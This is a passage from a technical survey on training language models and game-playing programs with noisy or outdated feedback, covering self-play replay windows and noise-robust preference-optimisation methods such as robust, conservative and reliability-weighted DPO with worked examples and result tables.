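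Systematic errors can reverse this result. Suppose the supervisor makes mistakes on only one kind of question, which makes up 40% of each round, and always gives the same wrong answer. In the first round, it gets all these questions wrong. Over all ten rounds, 56% of the labels on them are wrong, so a model trained on all the data learns the mistake. In the last three rounds, only 22% are wrong, so a model trained on just those rounds learns the right answer.

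Iterated amplification can produce repeated errors of this sort. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the expert program returned a question mark whenever the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive. A weak model would often give such subanswers on hard questions, and the resulting targets would all be question marks. If those pairs stayed in the dataset, the model could keep learning to answer "?" long after it could help find the real answer. Removing old pairs makes the most sense in this case, though a developer could also delete only the question marks.

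### Replay windows in self-play

Programs that learn games by playing against themselves must also decide how long to keep old data. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, a Go program that learns much like DeepMind's AlphaZero. A neural network assigns probabilities to moves and estimates who will win. A search guided by the network examines possible continuations and usually produces better move probabilities than the network's own. Those probabilities and the result of the game become training targets. An untrained network guides the search badly, so the first games contain little information about good play.

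KataGo trained on positions drawn at random from a window of the most recent data. Wu made the window grow with the total number of positions generated, N:

window = c × [1 + β × ((N/c)^α − 1) / α]

Here c is 250,000, α is 0.75 and β is 0.4. When the window first fills, every ten new positions enlarge it by four and push out six old ones. Growth then slows, so the window holds a shrinking share of all the data:

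| Positions generated | Window | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 250,000 | 100% |
| 1 million | 0.5 million | 49% |
| 10 million | 2.2 million | 22% |
| 100 million | 12 million | 12% |

By the end of the 19-day main run, the window held about 22 million of 241 million positions, or 9%. KataGo had moved through four network sizes by then, and all the positions in the window came from games played with the largest. The best network of the smallest size was about 1,350 Elo points weaker, which corresponds to roughly one win in 2,400 games.

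A growing window suits a learner that improves quickly at first and slowly later. At the start, a target can go out of date within a few hundred thousand positions. Near the end, a position from 20 million positions ago comes from a player of almost the same strength, so keeping it adds variety with little loss of quality.

A window that is too small can cause overfitting, in which the network fits the stored positions closely but does worse on new ones. KataGo normally searched deeply on about a quarter of moves and recorded only those positions. In one comparison run, it searched 600 steps on every move, and an informal test of this set-up showed major overfitting. Wu attributes this to a lack of data. One likely reason is that a window of the same size covers far fewer games when every move is recorded, and positions from one game resemble each other. Wu doubled the window for that run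 but suspects that this did not fully solve the problem, because the program's strength jumped when it switched to a larger network.

A weaker player's data can still help fill the window. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes training existing KataGo models further, starting with their old data in the window. Without that data, the default window would have started small and caused overfitting. Filling a larger window entirely with new games would have taken a lot of compute at the start. The paper's window-size formula has an exponent of 0.65. For a run as long as KataGo's, it would give a final window of about 13.5 million positions, compared with the original 22 million.

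Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, used a similar design for a chess program trained for 2.5 days on eight graphics cards. Its window could grow from 600,000 to 20 million positions. The small early window was meant to replace the weakest play quickly, and the larger one to preserve variety. When Braun selected the final network, the window held 16 million of 209 million positions, or about 8%, close to KataGo's share. The average sampled position was by then about two hours old.

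Each new position allowed about four uses in training, compared with ten in iterated amplification. In 90-minute tests, allowing 6.25 or 8 uses gave similar playing strength. Braun also tried refreshing the targets of old positions by searching them again with the latest network, but did not measure whether this was a better use of computing time than playing new games. Neither Wu nor Braun reports how much strength the growing window added, so their similar designs are only weak evidence that it helps.

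Recent targets are better only if the supervisor has improved. KataGo's self-play networks were averages of recent parameter snapshots, and each candidate had to win at least 100 of 200 games against the current network to replace it. Braun skipped such matches for routine updates but learned to require them when switching to a larger network. An earlier version of the system switched once the larger network's training loss was low enough, and it promoted a network about 270 Elo points weaker than the one it replaced. Extra training on the same stored positions had lowered the larger network's loss without making it the better player.

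### What recent feedback leaves out

In iterated amplification, the training program keeps drawing questions from the same broad set, so removing old question-answer pairs need not leave a gap in what the model practises. Self-play does not guarantee this coverage, because the learner's own moves determine which positions arise and the developer may filter them further.

An earlier version of Braun's chess program left the last part of very long games out of its main training targets, to stop noisy positions from dominating the data, and searched those positions less. At the worst stage, this affected about one move in seven. The network had little practice at finishing won games, and 27% to 32% of games reached the length limit without a result. The program labelled the whole of each unfinished game with an estimate from a shallow search. Between 36% and 38% of new training positions had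 such a label, which made the network even worse at finishing games.

The program recovered after Braun restored full searches and training targets for endings and changed several other settings, so we don't know how much each change contributed. The bad labels eventually left the window, but their effect on the network may have lasted longer.

KataGo, by contrast, greatly reduced the influence of lopsided late positions without removing them all. When the losing side's estimated chance of winning had been below 5% for five turns in a row, the program recorded positions with a probability that fell towards 10% as that chance approached zero. The network therefore still saw some examples of how such games end. The two programs differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but a weight of a tenth is clearly safer than zero when the developer isn't sure what the network will learn from a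 group of examples.

Meta trained Llama 2 in rounds. The newest model wrote several answers to each prompt, the best reward model available picked one, and the next version trained on the chosen answers. Up to the third version, Meta used only answers from the previous round. Overall performance kept improving, but the third version was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming lines. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier rounds. *Llama 2* reports that this considerably improved performance and fixed the problem, but it gives no figures. The evidence for the original decline was also qualitative, based on reading outputs.

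Copying from one version to the next may explain the loss. Meta trained each version from the base model, so a new version could learn a skill from an earlier round only if the latest answers contained enough examples of it. If the second version rhymed a little less often, or the reward model rarely picked its rhymes, the third had fewer rhymes to learn from. Meta dropped model-written answers but continued to train the helpfulness reward model on all of Meta's own helpfulness comparisons, so this episode does not show what happens when a developer drops old human judgements.

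A model can also forget earlier training when the kind of feedback changes. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) describes a model that called itself "ChatGLM" after training on demonstrations but "an AI assistant" after reinforcement learning. The paper suggests that this happened because the two stages used different kinds of data, or because the reward model could not judge such details. It proposes adding a next-token loss from supervised training to the reinforcement-learning stage, so that the model would keep training on behaviour the reward does not cover.

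Relying on the latest preference batches for DPO carried a similar risk for Llama 3, but other parts of the process may have protected older skills. Annotators compared answers from different models, whose training data could differ. Meta usually sampled new demonstrations from the best model of the previous round, but could instead use the best checkpoint for a particular skill. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta also averaged the parameters of models trained on different versions of the data or with different settings. None of these measures guarantees that the latest batches cover everything, especially as Meta made prompts harder in areas where the model lagged.

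Selecting data by quality can leave gaps even when its age isn't considered. Meta had earlier versions of Llama 3 grade code samples for correctness and style, and initially kept only those with full marks. Benchmark scores fell, mainly because the filter removed too many samples with difficult prompts. Meta restored the balance by revising answers to some of the hardest prompts until the answers passed.

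A developer can generate fresh answers and still keep the old ones. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports that sampling from the updated model was far more sample-efficient than always sampling from the starting checkpoint. To test methods for reducing forgetting, it collected the best of 32 answers throughout the run, then trained the starting checkpoint on the collection. The final training data therefore included the improved model's better answers as well as earlier ones.

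## Correcting for a known error rate

A developer who knows how often each source of feedback is wrong does not need to judge the feedback's quality by its age. When sources answer the same question independently, their error rates determine exactly the best weight for each answer. For preference pairs, the developer can include a known error rate in the loss so that random errors cancel out on average.

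### Weights for independent labels

Suppose several annotators answer a yes-or-no question, and both answers are equally likely at the outset. A vote from an annotator who is right with probability p multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote adds log(p/(1 − p)) to the total for its answer. This is the log-odds weight used earlier for careless annotators. The answer with the larger total is more likely to be right.

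If early annotators are right 60% of the time and late ones 90%, their labels have weights of 0.41 and 2.20. Five early labels that agree have a total weight of 2.03, so one late label that contradicts them outweighs them. Six have a total weight of 2.43 and outweigh the late label. Both results are close, since the late label has a 54% chance of being right against five early ones and a 44% chance against six.

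An annotator with 50% accuracy has a weight of zero, because their labels are no better than coin tosses. Below 50% the weight is negative, so the developer should reverse the labels rather than discount them. For example, labels that are right 40% of the time have a weight of −0.41. Few annotators are wrong more than half the time on every kind of question, but many may be wrong that often on questions with a tempting wrong answer.

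The log-odds rule fails when annotators share mistakes. Suppose the early guidelines mislead every annotator on 20% of questions, and on the rest each annotator is independently right 75% of the time, so each is right 60% of the time overall. If six of them agree, the rule gives their answer a 92% chance of being right, but the true chance is only 42%, because the guidelines misled them on most of the questions where all six agree.

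### When every label has the same error rate

If 20% of the labels from every source are wrong, every label gets the same log-odds weight. Weighting all labels equally only rescales the loss, so the same parameters minimise it.

Random errors do change the optimum, however. Suppose 90% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and mistakes flip 20% of the labels. The share of labels that favour A is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. Ordinary DPO fits this share, so it learns a gap of 1.05 between the implicit rewards of A and B instead of the correct 2.20. The model still ranks A above B, but too weakly, and applying the same weight to every label cannot fix that.

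Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, changed the loss itself. If L(observed) is the DPO loss for a pair as recorded and L(flipped) is the loss with the two answers swapped, robust DPO uses:

loss = [(1 − ε) × L(observed) − ε × L(flipped)] / (1 − 2ε)

To see why, write L₊ for the loss under the true label and L₋ for the loss under the wrong one. With probability 1 − ε the label is right and the numerator is (1 − ε)L₊ − εL₋. With probability ε it is wrong and the numerator is (1 − ε)L₋ − εL₊. The L₋ terms cancel in the average, leaving (1 − 2ε)L₊. Dividing by 1 − 2ε gives L₊, the loss under the true label.

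At an error rate of ε = 0.2, robust DPO multiplies the loss for the label as given by 1.33 and the loss for the flipped label by −0.33, then adds the two. If the policy puts the better answer one point ahead, the ordinary loss is 0.31 for a correct label and 1.31 for a wrong one. Robust DPO changes these to −0.02 and 1.65. With four correct labels for every wrong one, the average is 0.31, the same as if all the labels were correct, and the calculation doesn't require identifying the wrong ones.

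Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that robust DPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the weight that DPO gives each pair in the gradient. It therefore discounts no pairs and pushes harder towards every recorded preference, including the wrong ones. Because correct labels outnumber wrong ones, the net push is in the right direction and stronger than DPO's.

The price is a noisier loss. For a given gap between the two implicit rewards, its variance is proportional to ε(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε)², which grows without limit as ε approaches 0.5:

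| ε | Factor on observed loss | Factor on flipped loss | Variance, for a gap of 1 | Data needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.13 | −0.13 | 0.14 | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.44 | 2.8 times |
| 0.3 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.3 | 6.3 times |
| 0.4 | 3 | −2 | 6 | 25 times |
| 0.45 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 25 | 100 times |

The last column comes from Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' bound on how far the trained policy's expected reward falls short of the best policy's. The bound is proportional to √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε), for d parameters and n pairs, so matching the accuracy of clean labels takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data. It applies to log-linear policies with a known error rate and a reference policy that produces sufficiently varied answers. A better loss function could not remove the need for most of this extra data, because when people's preferences are nearly even,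 a noisy label carries only (1 − 2ε)² as much information as a clean one.

If every pair has the same error rate, the developer can drop the division by 1 − 2ε without changing the optimum. This reduces the variance, but it shrinks the signal in the same proportion as the noise, so the developer still needs just as much data.

If error rates differ between batches, the division gives more weight to the worse labels. Suppose early labels are wrong 40% of the time and late ones 10%. At the start of training, when the policy does not yet prefer either answer, robust DPO weights an early pair's gradient four times as heavily as a late one's. Multiplying each pair's corrected loss by (1 − 2ε)², which is 0.04 for early pairs and 0.64 for late ones, accounts for the difference in noise and reduces the early pair's weight to a quarter of the late one's. A developer with batches of unequal quality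 therefore needs to discount the noisier labels as well as correct for errors.

### Conservative DPO

Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, adds the flipped loss instead of subtracting it:

loss = (1 − ε) × L(observed) + ε × L(flipped)

This is a form of label smoothing, which replaces a fully certain label with a probability. At ε = 0.2, training treats each recorded preference as 80% likely to be right. For a pair with a single label, training stops widening the gap at 1.39, where the policy gives the recorded preference a probability of 80%.

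Conservative DPO's smoothing makes the dilution worse. In the example where 90% of people prefer A and 74% of the labels favour it, conservative DPO learns a 64% preference for A. Robust DPO recovers the 90%, given enough data.

Smoothing limits the harm from memorisation. A large model can fit an individual pair without learning anything general from it. Robust DPO keeps pushing the model to widen the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, however large it already is, so nothing in the loss stops the model from becoming ever more certain of a wrong label. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' proof avoids this problem by assuming that the parameters stay within fixed limits. In practice, a short training run also limits how far the gap can grow.

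### How the two methods performed

In their original experiments, now mainly of historical interest, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier determined the correct preferences, and the researchers flipped each of the 10,000 training labels with probability 0.4. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO had an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. Ordinary DPO on the noisy labels scored 0.88, and conservative DPO, which uses label smoothing, did worse at 0.83. With a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, label smoothing scored 0.87, better than the ordinary loss at 0.78 but below the corrected loss at 0.94.

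The film-review task has a single simple goal, so 10,000 pairs may have been plenty even with 40% of the labels wrong. The researchers also tested the methods on Anthropic's dialogue data, where the true error rate is unknown. They tried four values of ε for robust DPO, and 0.1 worked best. With Llama-2-7b, robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for conservative DPO. Conservative DPO used the value of ε chosen for robust DPO, so tuning ε separately for it might have narrowed the difference.

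Robust DPO ranked lower in later tests. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) flipped 30% of labels at random, the kind of noise robust DPO assumes. With Llama-2-7B, robust DPO's average score from an independent reward model was 3.30, above conservative DPO (3.18) and DPO (2.66) but below Dr. DPO (3.39), β-DPO (3.42), SamS (3.68) and the paper's own method, PORT (3.82). Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), weights each pair by a method designed to withstand changes in the data distribution. SamS filters the data, and PORT weights individual token positions according to the probability the policy assigns to the rejected token relative to the chosen one.

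The clearest result is that all the noise-tolerant methods beat plain DPO. The differences between robust DPO, conservative DPO, β-DPO and Dr. DPO are small relative to the variation across three training runs, although robust DPO had a higher win rate than Dr. DPO with this model. Apparently, an unbiased loss does not guarantee the best results in practice, even when the errors are random.

Zhu and colleagues' analysis also suggests that discounting suspicious pairs can start too early. With uniform random flips, their guarantee of a less biased gradient holds only if ε exceeds the average probability the policy assigns to the wrong order. At the start of training, an undecided policy assigns 50% to the wrong order, so the condition fails for any ε below 0.5. Lowering a pair's weight then removes more correct signal than noise.

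### Error rates that vary between examples

A single ε is a poor description of annotators who make most of their mistakes on long or confusing answers. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each pair its own flip probability, εₓ. If p is the probability that the policy assigns to the recorded preference, their flipping-aware loss is:

loss = −log[(1 − εₓ)p + εₓ(1 − p)]

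The expression in brackets is the probability of seeing the recorded label once possible mistakes are included. The resulting gradient weights differ sharply from those of the earlier methods. For an error rate of 0.2, they are:

| Method | Policy agrees with label by 2 points | Policy undecided | Policy disagrees by 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO | −0.08 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
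| Robust DPO | 0.45 | 0.83 | 1.21 |
| Flipping-aware DPO | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

When the policy strongly contradicts a label, the flipping-aware loss gives the label about a quarter of the weight DPO would. This limits the harm from wrong labels, but it also slows learning when the policy is the one that's wrong. At εₓ = 0.5 the weight is zero, and above 0.5 it is negative, so training pushes towards the opposite preference. The log-odds rule also gives negative weight to annotators who are less than 50% accurate.

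Xu and colleagues estimate εₓ with a logistic regression on the lengths of the two answers, how predictable they are under the policy, and their implicit rewards. After a warm-up phase, they alternate between training this flipping model and the policy. They prove that the loss has the same optimum as training on clean labels if the flip probabilities are correct. They also prove that training finds the correct flipping model if the policy already predicts true preferences. In practice, neither the flipping model nor the policy is correct at the start, so these proofs do not guarantee that joint training will succeed.

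The features also have the same values regardless of which answer the annotator preferred. The flipping model can therefore learn that annotators often make mistakes when two answers differ greatly in length, but not that they tend to choose the longer one by mistake.

To test the method, Xu and colleagues used a randomly initialised logistic model to choose which labels to flip, so the errors were systematic. They restricted their own flipping model to length features to imitate an imperfect match with real errors. On clean test pairs from UltraFeedback, the trained Pythia-1B policy had these reward accuracies:

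| Labels flipped | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | Flipping-aware DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

Robust DPO helped when 20% of labels were flipped, but at 40% it did worse than both plain DPO and chance. This is probably because the flips were concentrated among pairs with similar features. A uniform correction pushes harder towards the recorded label everywhere, including among pairs where most labels are wrong.

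Flipping-aware DPO's large lead is partly due to the test's design, because the simulated errors came from the same type of model that the method uses to detect them. In the row without added flips, which is closer to ordinary use, the method beat its best rival by 2.3 points in accuracy but had no advantage in win rate (66.9%, compared with 67.0% for DPO).

Noisy labels can also make a model's responses much worse while only slightly reducing its ranking accuracy. On another dataset, HH_Golden, flipping 10% of labels reduced DPO's accuracy only from 99% to 94%, but its win rate against its starting model fell from 87% to 34%. With the same noise, robust DPO's win rate was 83% and flipping-aware DPO's was 89%.

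### Modelling what annotators can judge

Another approach is to model the annotator's knowledge. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how closely an annotator's feedback is likely to match their true preferences. Multiplying the score gap by a reliability k is a simple way to illustrate the idea:

probability of choosing A = σ(k × (score of A − score of B))

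Suppose a factual error and a rude tone each make an answer three points worse. Annotators notice rudeness easily (k = 1), so they choose the polite answer 95% of the time. They often cannot check the facts (k = 0.2), so they choose the accurate answer only 65% of the time. An ordinary reward model trained on these choices would assign 0.6 points to accuracy and 3 to politeness. A model given both values of k would assign 3 points to each. In a test with annotators who were likely to be unreliable, the workshop paper's adjustment produced preference models that gave factuality more weight than models produced by existing methods.

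The values of k must be estimated. *RE-PO* lists inconsistent instructions, varying expertise and low-effort feedback among the causes of wrong labels, and each cause would need its own estimate. If k is unknown, the labels alone may not show whether people cannot recognise factual errors or do not care about them.

### When the assumed error rate is wrong

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume that ε is known, and did not test a wrong value against a known true one. The loss functions themselves show what should happen. In the earlier example, 90% of people prefer A, the true error rate is 20%, and 74% of labels favour A. With unlimited data, the learned preference for A depends on the assumed rate as follows:

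| Assumed ε | Robust DPO | Conservative DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 74% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 69% |
| 0.2 (correct) | 90% | 64% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 62% |
| 0.3 | Approaches 100%, with no finite gap | 60% |

For robust DPO, overestimating ε is riskier than underestimating it. An underestimate leaves some of the dilution in place and is at worst equivalent to ordinary DPO, whereas an overestimate exaggerates the preference. Once the assumed rate exceeds 26%, the share of labels that favour B, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Any overestimate has this effect on questions where everyone truly agrees, so those questions are the most sensitive. With conservative DPO, raising the assumed rate only makes training more cautious.

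If the true error rate is below 50% and the same for every pair, using the wrong value for ε changes the strength of the learned preference but not its direction. Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore a weak test of ε. The value of 0.1 that worked best on Anthropic's data may have been a good training setting without being the true error rate.

The labels alone can't show whether disagreement comes from errors or from real differences in preference. A 74% share for A could mean that 90% of people prefer A and a fifth of the labels are wrong, or that 74% prefer A and every label is right. In the second case, correcting for errors would overstate the majority's share and treat some real minority preferences as mistakes.

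*DPO-PRO* allows for uncertainty about the preference probabilities and is designed to be less conservative than earlier methods that do this. A developer can also measure the error rate directly by asking experts to recheck a random sample of labels. If 80 of 400 labels are wrong, the 95% interval for ε is about 16% to 24%. In the example, robust DPO would learn a preference of 85% at the lower end and 96% at the upper end. The lower end is safer because overestimating ε does more damage. Checking each type of question separately would take more expert time, but it could reveal groups in which most labels are wrong, which an overall rate of 20% would hide.

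## Estimating which labels are wrong, and the errors this misses

A developer who could identify each wrong label would not need to discount or correct the rest. Experts cannot recheck every label in a large dataset, so several methods estimate each label's reliability from the model's behaviour during training, evaluations by other models, or a small set of carefully checked examples. All of these methods miss some wrong labels and flag some correct ones.

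### Signals of a wrong label

The easiest signal to compute is a high training loss. A model tends to learn patterns that recur across many examples before it memorises exceptions, so a label that still has a high loss after some training may be wrong. Small-loss selection keeps the examples with the lowest losses and gives the others a weight of zero. In DPO, a pair has a loss of 0.13 if the policy's implicit reward is two points higher for the response labelled as better, and 2.13 if it is two points lower. At the start of training the policy is identical to the reference model, so every pair has a loss of 0.69 and the method needs a warm-up period.

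Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) tested this kind of selection in simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. They generated comparisons from a known set of preferences and measured the error in each method's estimate as a fraction of the size of the true parameters. With 20% of labels flipped at random, discarding the comparisons with the highest losses reduced the error from 0.56 to 0.30. With no flips, it raised the error from 0.16 to 0.72, probably because some surprising labels are correct. If 90% of people prefer answer A, one correct label in ten favours B, and a model trained without those labels learns that nearly everyone prefers A.

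Developers can also have several reward models score the same pair, then discount, remove or flip the label if it conflicts with most of the models' scores. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) reviews 13 methods for cleaning preference data and groups them by whether they find unreliable pairs using a language model as a judge, reward models or simple rules.

A model's uncertainty helps in interpreting its disagreement with a label. One way to measure uncertainty is to score the same answer several times with different parts of the network randomly switched off, a technique called dropout. If the scores vary widely, the disagreement is weak evidence against the label. Uncertainty can then be a reason to give the example more weight, because the model still has something to learn from it.

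The last signal requires a small set of trusted examples. Ren, Zeng and colleagues described an influential version in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (2018), before the current generation of language models. After one small training step, the loss on the trusted set changes by approximately:

change in trusted loss = −learning rate × (w₁ g₁·g_trusted + … + wₙ gₙ·g_trusted)

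The product gᵢ·g_trusted is positive when the gradient of example i points in a similar direction to the gradient of the trusted set. Such an example gets a positive weight because training on it also lowers the loss on the trusted set. An example with a negative product gets a weight of zero.

The best discount also depends on how much damage a wrong label could do. For token-level weights, Zhu and colleagues derive a weight proportional to exp(−λ × flip probability × gradient size), where λ sets the strength of the discount. A label that is probably wrong therefore needs little discounting if its gradient is small enough that it barely affects the model.

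### Reliability-Weighted DPO

Luo and colleagues estimate a label's reliability from the policy's disagreement with it. They assign each pair a probability w that its label reflects the true preference. They then use the flipping-aware loss of Xu and colleagues, with w in place of 1 − εₓ. A pair trains as in ordinary DPO when w is 1, has no influence when w is 0.5, and trains as if its label were flipped when w is 0. Xu and colleagues predict reliability from features such as length, whereas Luo and colleagues' Reliability-Weighted DPO estimates it separately for each pair.

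With a free number for every pair, the method could explain away any disagreement by setting w to 0. A penalty prevents this. With u = −log w, the penalty is:

- λu − u²/(2a), for u up to aλ
- aλ²/2, for any larger u

The penalty's initial slope, λ, keeps w at exactly 1 for every label that is consistent with the policy or only mildly contradicts it. The penalty then levels off, so a strong enough contradiction can reverse the label completely.

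Training a language model starts with ordinary DPO for the first 7% of updates. After that, the program measures the gap between the two implicit rewards for each pair and divides it by a robust estimate of the standard deviation of recent gaps. In the main experiment, w fell below 1 when the policy contradicted the label by more than 0.85 standard deviations. At two standard deviations it settled at about 0.64, and with these settings it could not fall below 0.54. Since 0.5 means no influence, a pair at 0.54 has less than a tenth of its usual influence, but its label is never reversed.

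### How much a single label can reveal

Even perfect knowledge of people's preferences would not reveal every wrong label. Suppose half the labels are flipped and the true gap between two answers' scores is d. Luo and colleagues show that the best possible guess about whether a label is flipped is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|). That is 27% for a gap of one point and 12% for a gap of two. A vote for the less popular answer may be a mistake or may come from someone who prefers that answer.

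With n pairs, the expected number of wrong guesses is roughly n × e^(−|d|), which drops below one only when the gap exceeds log n. By the theorem, if every gap exceeds log n by a fixed proportion, the chance of identifying every flip approaches 100% as n grows. If a fixed share of the pairs have gaps below some constant, that chance approaches zero for any method that has one label per pair.

For the 19,852 pairs in the language-model experiment, log n is 9.9. At that gap, only about one person in 20,000 would prefer the worse answer. Real preference data contain many pairs with smaller gaps, so a developer should not expect to find all the flipped labels. Training a good model is much easier, because it doesn't require a correct decision about every pair.

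Luo and colleagues also prove that their method can find the clear flips in a simple linear model if the initial fit points in roughly the right direction. Their proofs do not cover the settings they used for the language model.

### Why it could beat training on clean labels

The language-model test used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and UltraFeedback pairs with up to 30% of the labels flipped at random. A reward model compared the trained policies' answers with those of DPO trained on the unflipped labels for the same two epochs (passes through the data). The win rates, with ties counted as half, were:

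| Labels flipped | DPO | Robust DPO | PLC-DPO | Reliability-Weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | not tested | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 49.4% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 46.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 40.0% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

Robust DPO, which corrects for a known error rate, recovered only part of the lost performance. Reliability-Weighted DPO did better than DPO trained on clean labels, even when nearly a third of the labels it was trained on were flipped. This is surprising, because flipping labels at random adds no information.

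The method missed about 70% of the flipped labels, so finding and neutralising them cannot explain its results. It also wrongly flagged 11% to 13% of the unflipped labels. When 10% of labels were flipped, only 24% of those it flagged were actually flipped, and at 30% only half were. PLC-DPO won about as often, although its corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than random corrections would have.

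Both methods also beat DPO when no flips were added, so part of their advantage must come from something else. "Clean" here means only that Luo and colleagues had not flipped the labels. UltraFeedback's original labels may still contain mistakes, and discounting those could help.

Faster learning may be another reason. With no labels flipped, one epoch of Reliability-Weighted DPO had a win rate of 49% against two epochs of DPO, compared with 38% for one epoch of DPO. DPO gives the largest gradient weights to pairs whose labels the policy contradicts, and these pairs counteract the changes produced by the others. Reducing their influence could let the policy change more in the same number of steps. Training DPO for longer, or with a higher learning rate, would test this. Faster learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because with 30% of labels flipped, the second epoch raised the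 win rate of Reliability-Weighted DPO from 32% to 55%, but DPO's only from 26% to 35%.

Reliability-Weighted DPO wrote answers that one reward model scored higher, but it was less accurate than DPO at predicting the recorded preferences on clean held-out pairs. Its accuracy was 65.1% against DPO's 66.7% with no labels flipped, and 61.2% against 65.3% with 30% flipped.

The method could be gaining by discounting near-ties, where neither answer is much better and the label carries little information. Its rule does not do this directly, because a pair on which the policy has only a slight preference keeps w = 1. But the label on a near-tie is close to random, so a policy that has learned to favour one answer strongly will contradict many such labels. Some of the unflipped labels that the method flagged could be near-ties. Luo and colleagues leave ties for future work, so the size of this effect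 is unknown.

A comparison with PLC-DPO suggests that special treatment of near-ties isn't essential. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) divides each pair's training signal between three possibilities: the label is right, it is flipped, or the pair is a tie. The tie part grows when the policy's standardised preference is close to zero, and it discourages a large gap in either direction. Despite this explicit handling of near-ties, PLC-DPO's win rates were almost the same as the other method's.

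### DORM

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DORM*, combine several of these signals to train reward models. In the first stage, they use dropout to obtain a set of predicted scores for each example. The variance of the predictions, u, measures uncertainty. The disagreement, q, is the distance between the label and the average prediction, divided by the range of the predictions. The initial weight is:

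w₀ = exp(u − γq)

Here γ sets how heavily disagreement counts against an example. An example gets a high weight when the model is uncertain but roughly agrees with the label, and a low weight when the model confidently disagrees.

The second stage adjusts the weights to improve performance on a trusted validation set. DORM trains two copies of the reward model side by side, one on the weighted training data alone and the other on the same data plus the trusted set. If the second copy has a lower loss than the first on some of the training data, those data are consistent with the trusted examples, so their weight rises. This avoids training a new reward model for every possible set of weights, which exact optimisation would require. A penalty keeps the weights near their initial values.

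To save computation, Zhang and colleagues gave one weight to each of five datasets instead of one to each example. The average weight of HelpSteer2, a set of human ratings, rose from 0.26 to 0.32, while that of OffsetBias fell from 0.16 to 0.06. They interpret a falling weight as a sign of noisy or less reliable data, but it could also mean that the dataset is less relevant to the validation set. OffsetBias is meant to reduce common biases in models that judge answers, so a validation set with those biases would make good data of this kind look harmful.

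The trusted set accounted for most of the improvement on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models choose between answers. The model scored 85.3% with ordinary training, 86.4% with the initial weights alone, 89.1% with the second stage alone, and 90.2% with both. The ordinary model was also trained on the trusted examples, so DORM's advantage came from how it used them. Enlarging the trusted set from 3,500 to 10,000 examples raised the full method's score to 91.5%.

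DORM was less impressive at resisting flipped labels. In a test with a smaller reward model and no flips, it scored 69.5% and ordinary training scored 66.8%. After Zhang and colleagues flipped 10,000 of the 50,000 training labels, the scores were 65.6% and 62.0%. DORM lost 3.9 points and ordinary training lost 4.8, so most of DORM's lead was there before the labels were flipped. DORM weights whole datasets and cannot single out flipped labels within one, which may be why it prevented so little of the damage.

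### Auditing human preferences with a committee

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, looked for errors that people had actually made. They had eight reward models judge the pairs in Anthropic's public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness:

| Reward models that agreed with the human label | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
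| None | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 37.1% |

For more than a quarter of the labels, at most three of the eight agreed with the annotator. All eight disagreed with the label on one pair, in which a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The annotator preferred an answer that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys.

This share is not an error rate. Yeh and colleagues had three people re-examine 40 pairs from each group, and these annotators could also rate both answers good or both bad. Of the pairs where every reward model and most of the new annotators disagreed with the original label, Yeh and colleagues classified 64% as clear mistakes. Most of the rest involved differences in taste or standards, or two bad answers.

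Their cleaning method flips every label that all eight models contradict. Some of these flips must be wrong, because not every such label was a mistake. From the harmlessness data, the method also removes the pairs where only one to three models agreed with the label, because both answers were often harmful or irrelevant. This discards 31% of the harmlessness data. The method keeps the other pairs, including many that depend on personal taste.

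Yeh and colleagues then used DPO to train Llama-3-8B on the cleaned data. GPT-4o judged its answers against those of a model trained on the original data, and they won or tied on 77 of 100 prompts. This is good evidence of an improvement, but the figure overstates its size because ties count in full, so two equally good models would also score above 50%. The model trained on cleaned data predicted preferences with 83% accuracy, compared with 72% for the other model, but each was tested on its own version of the test set. Some of that difference may come from removing difficult pairs from the test.

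### Correct labels that look wrong

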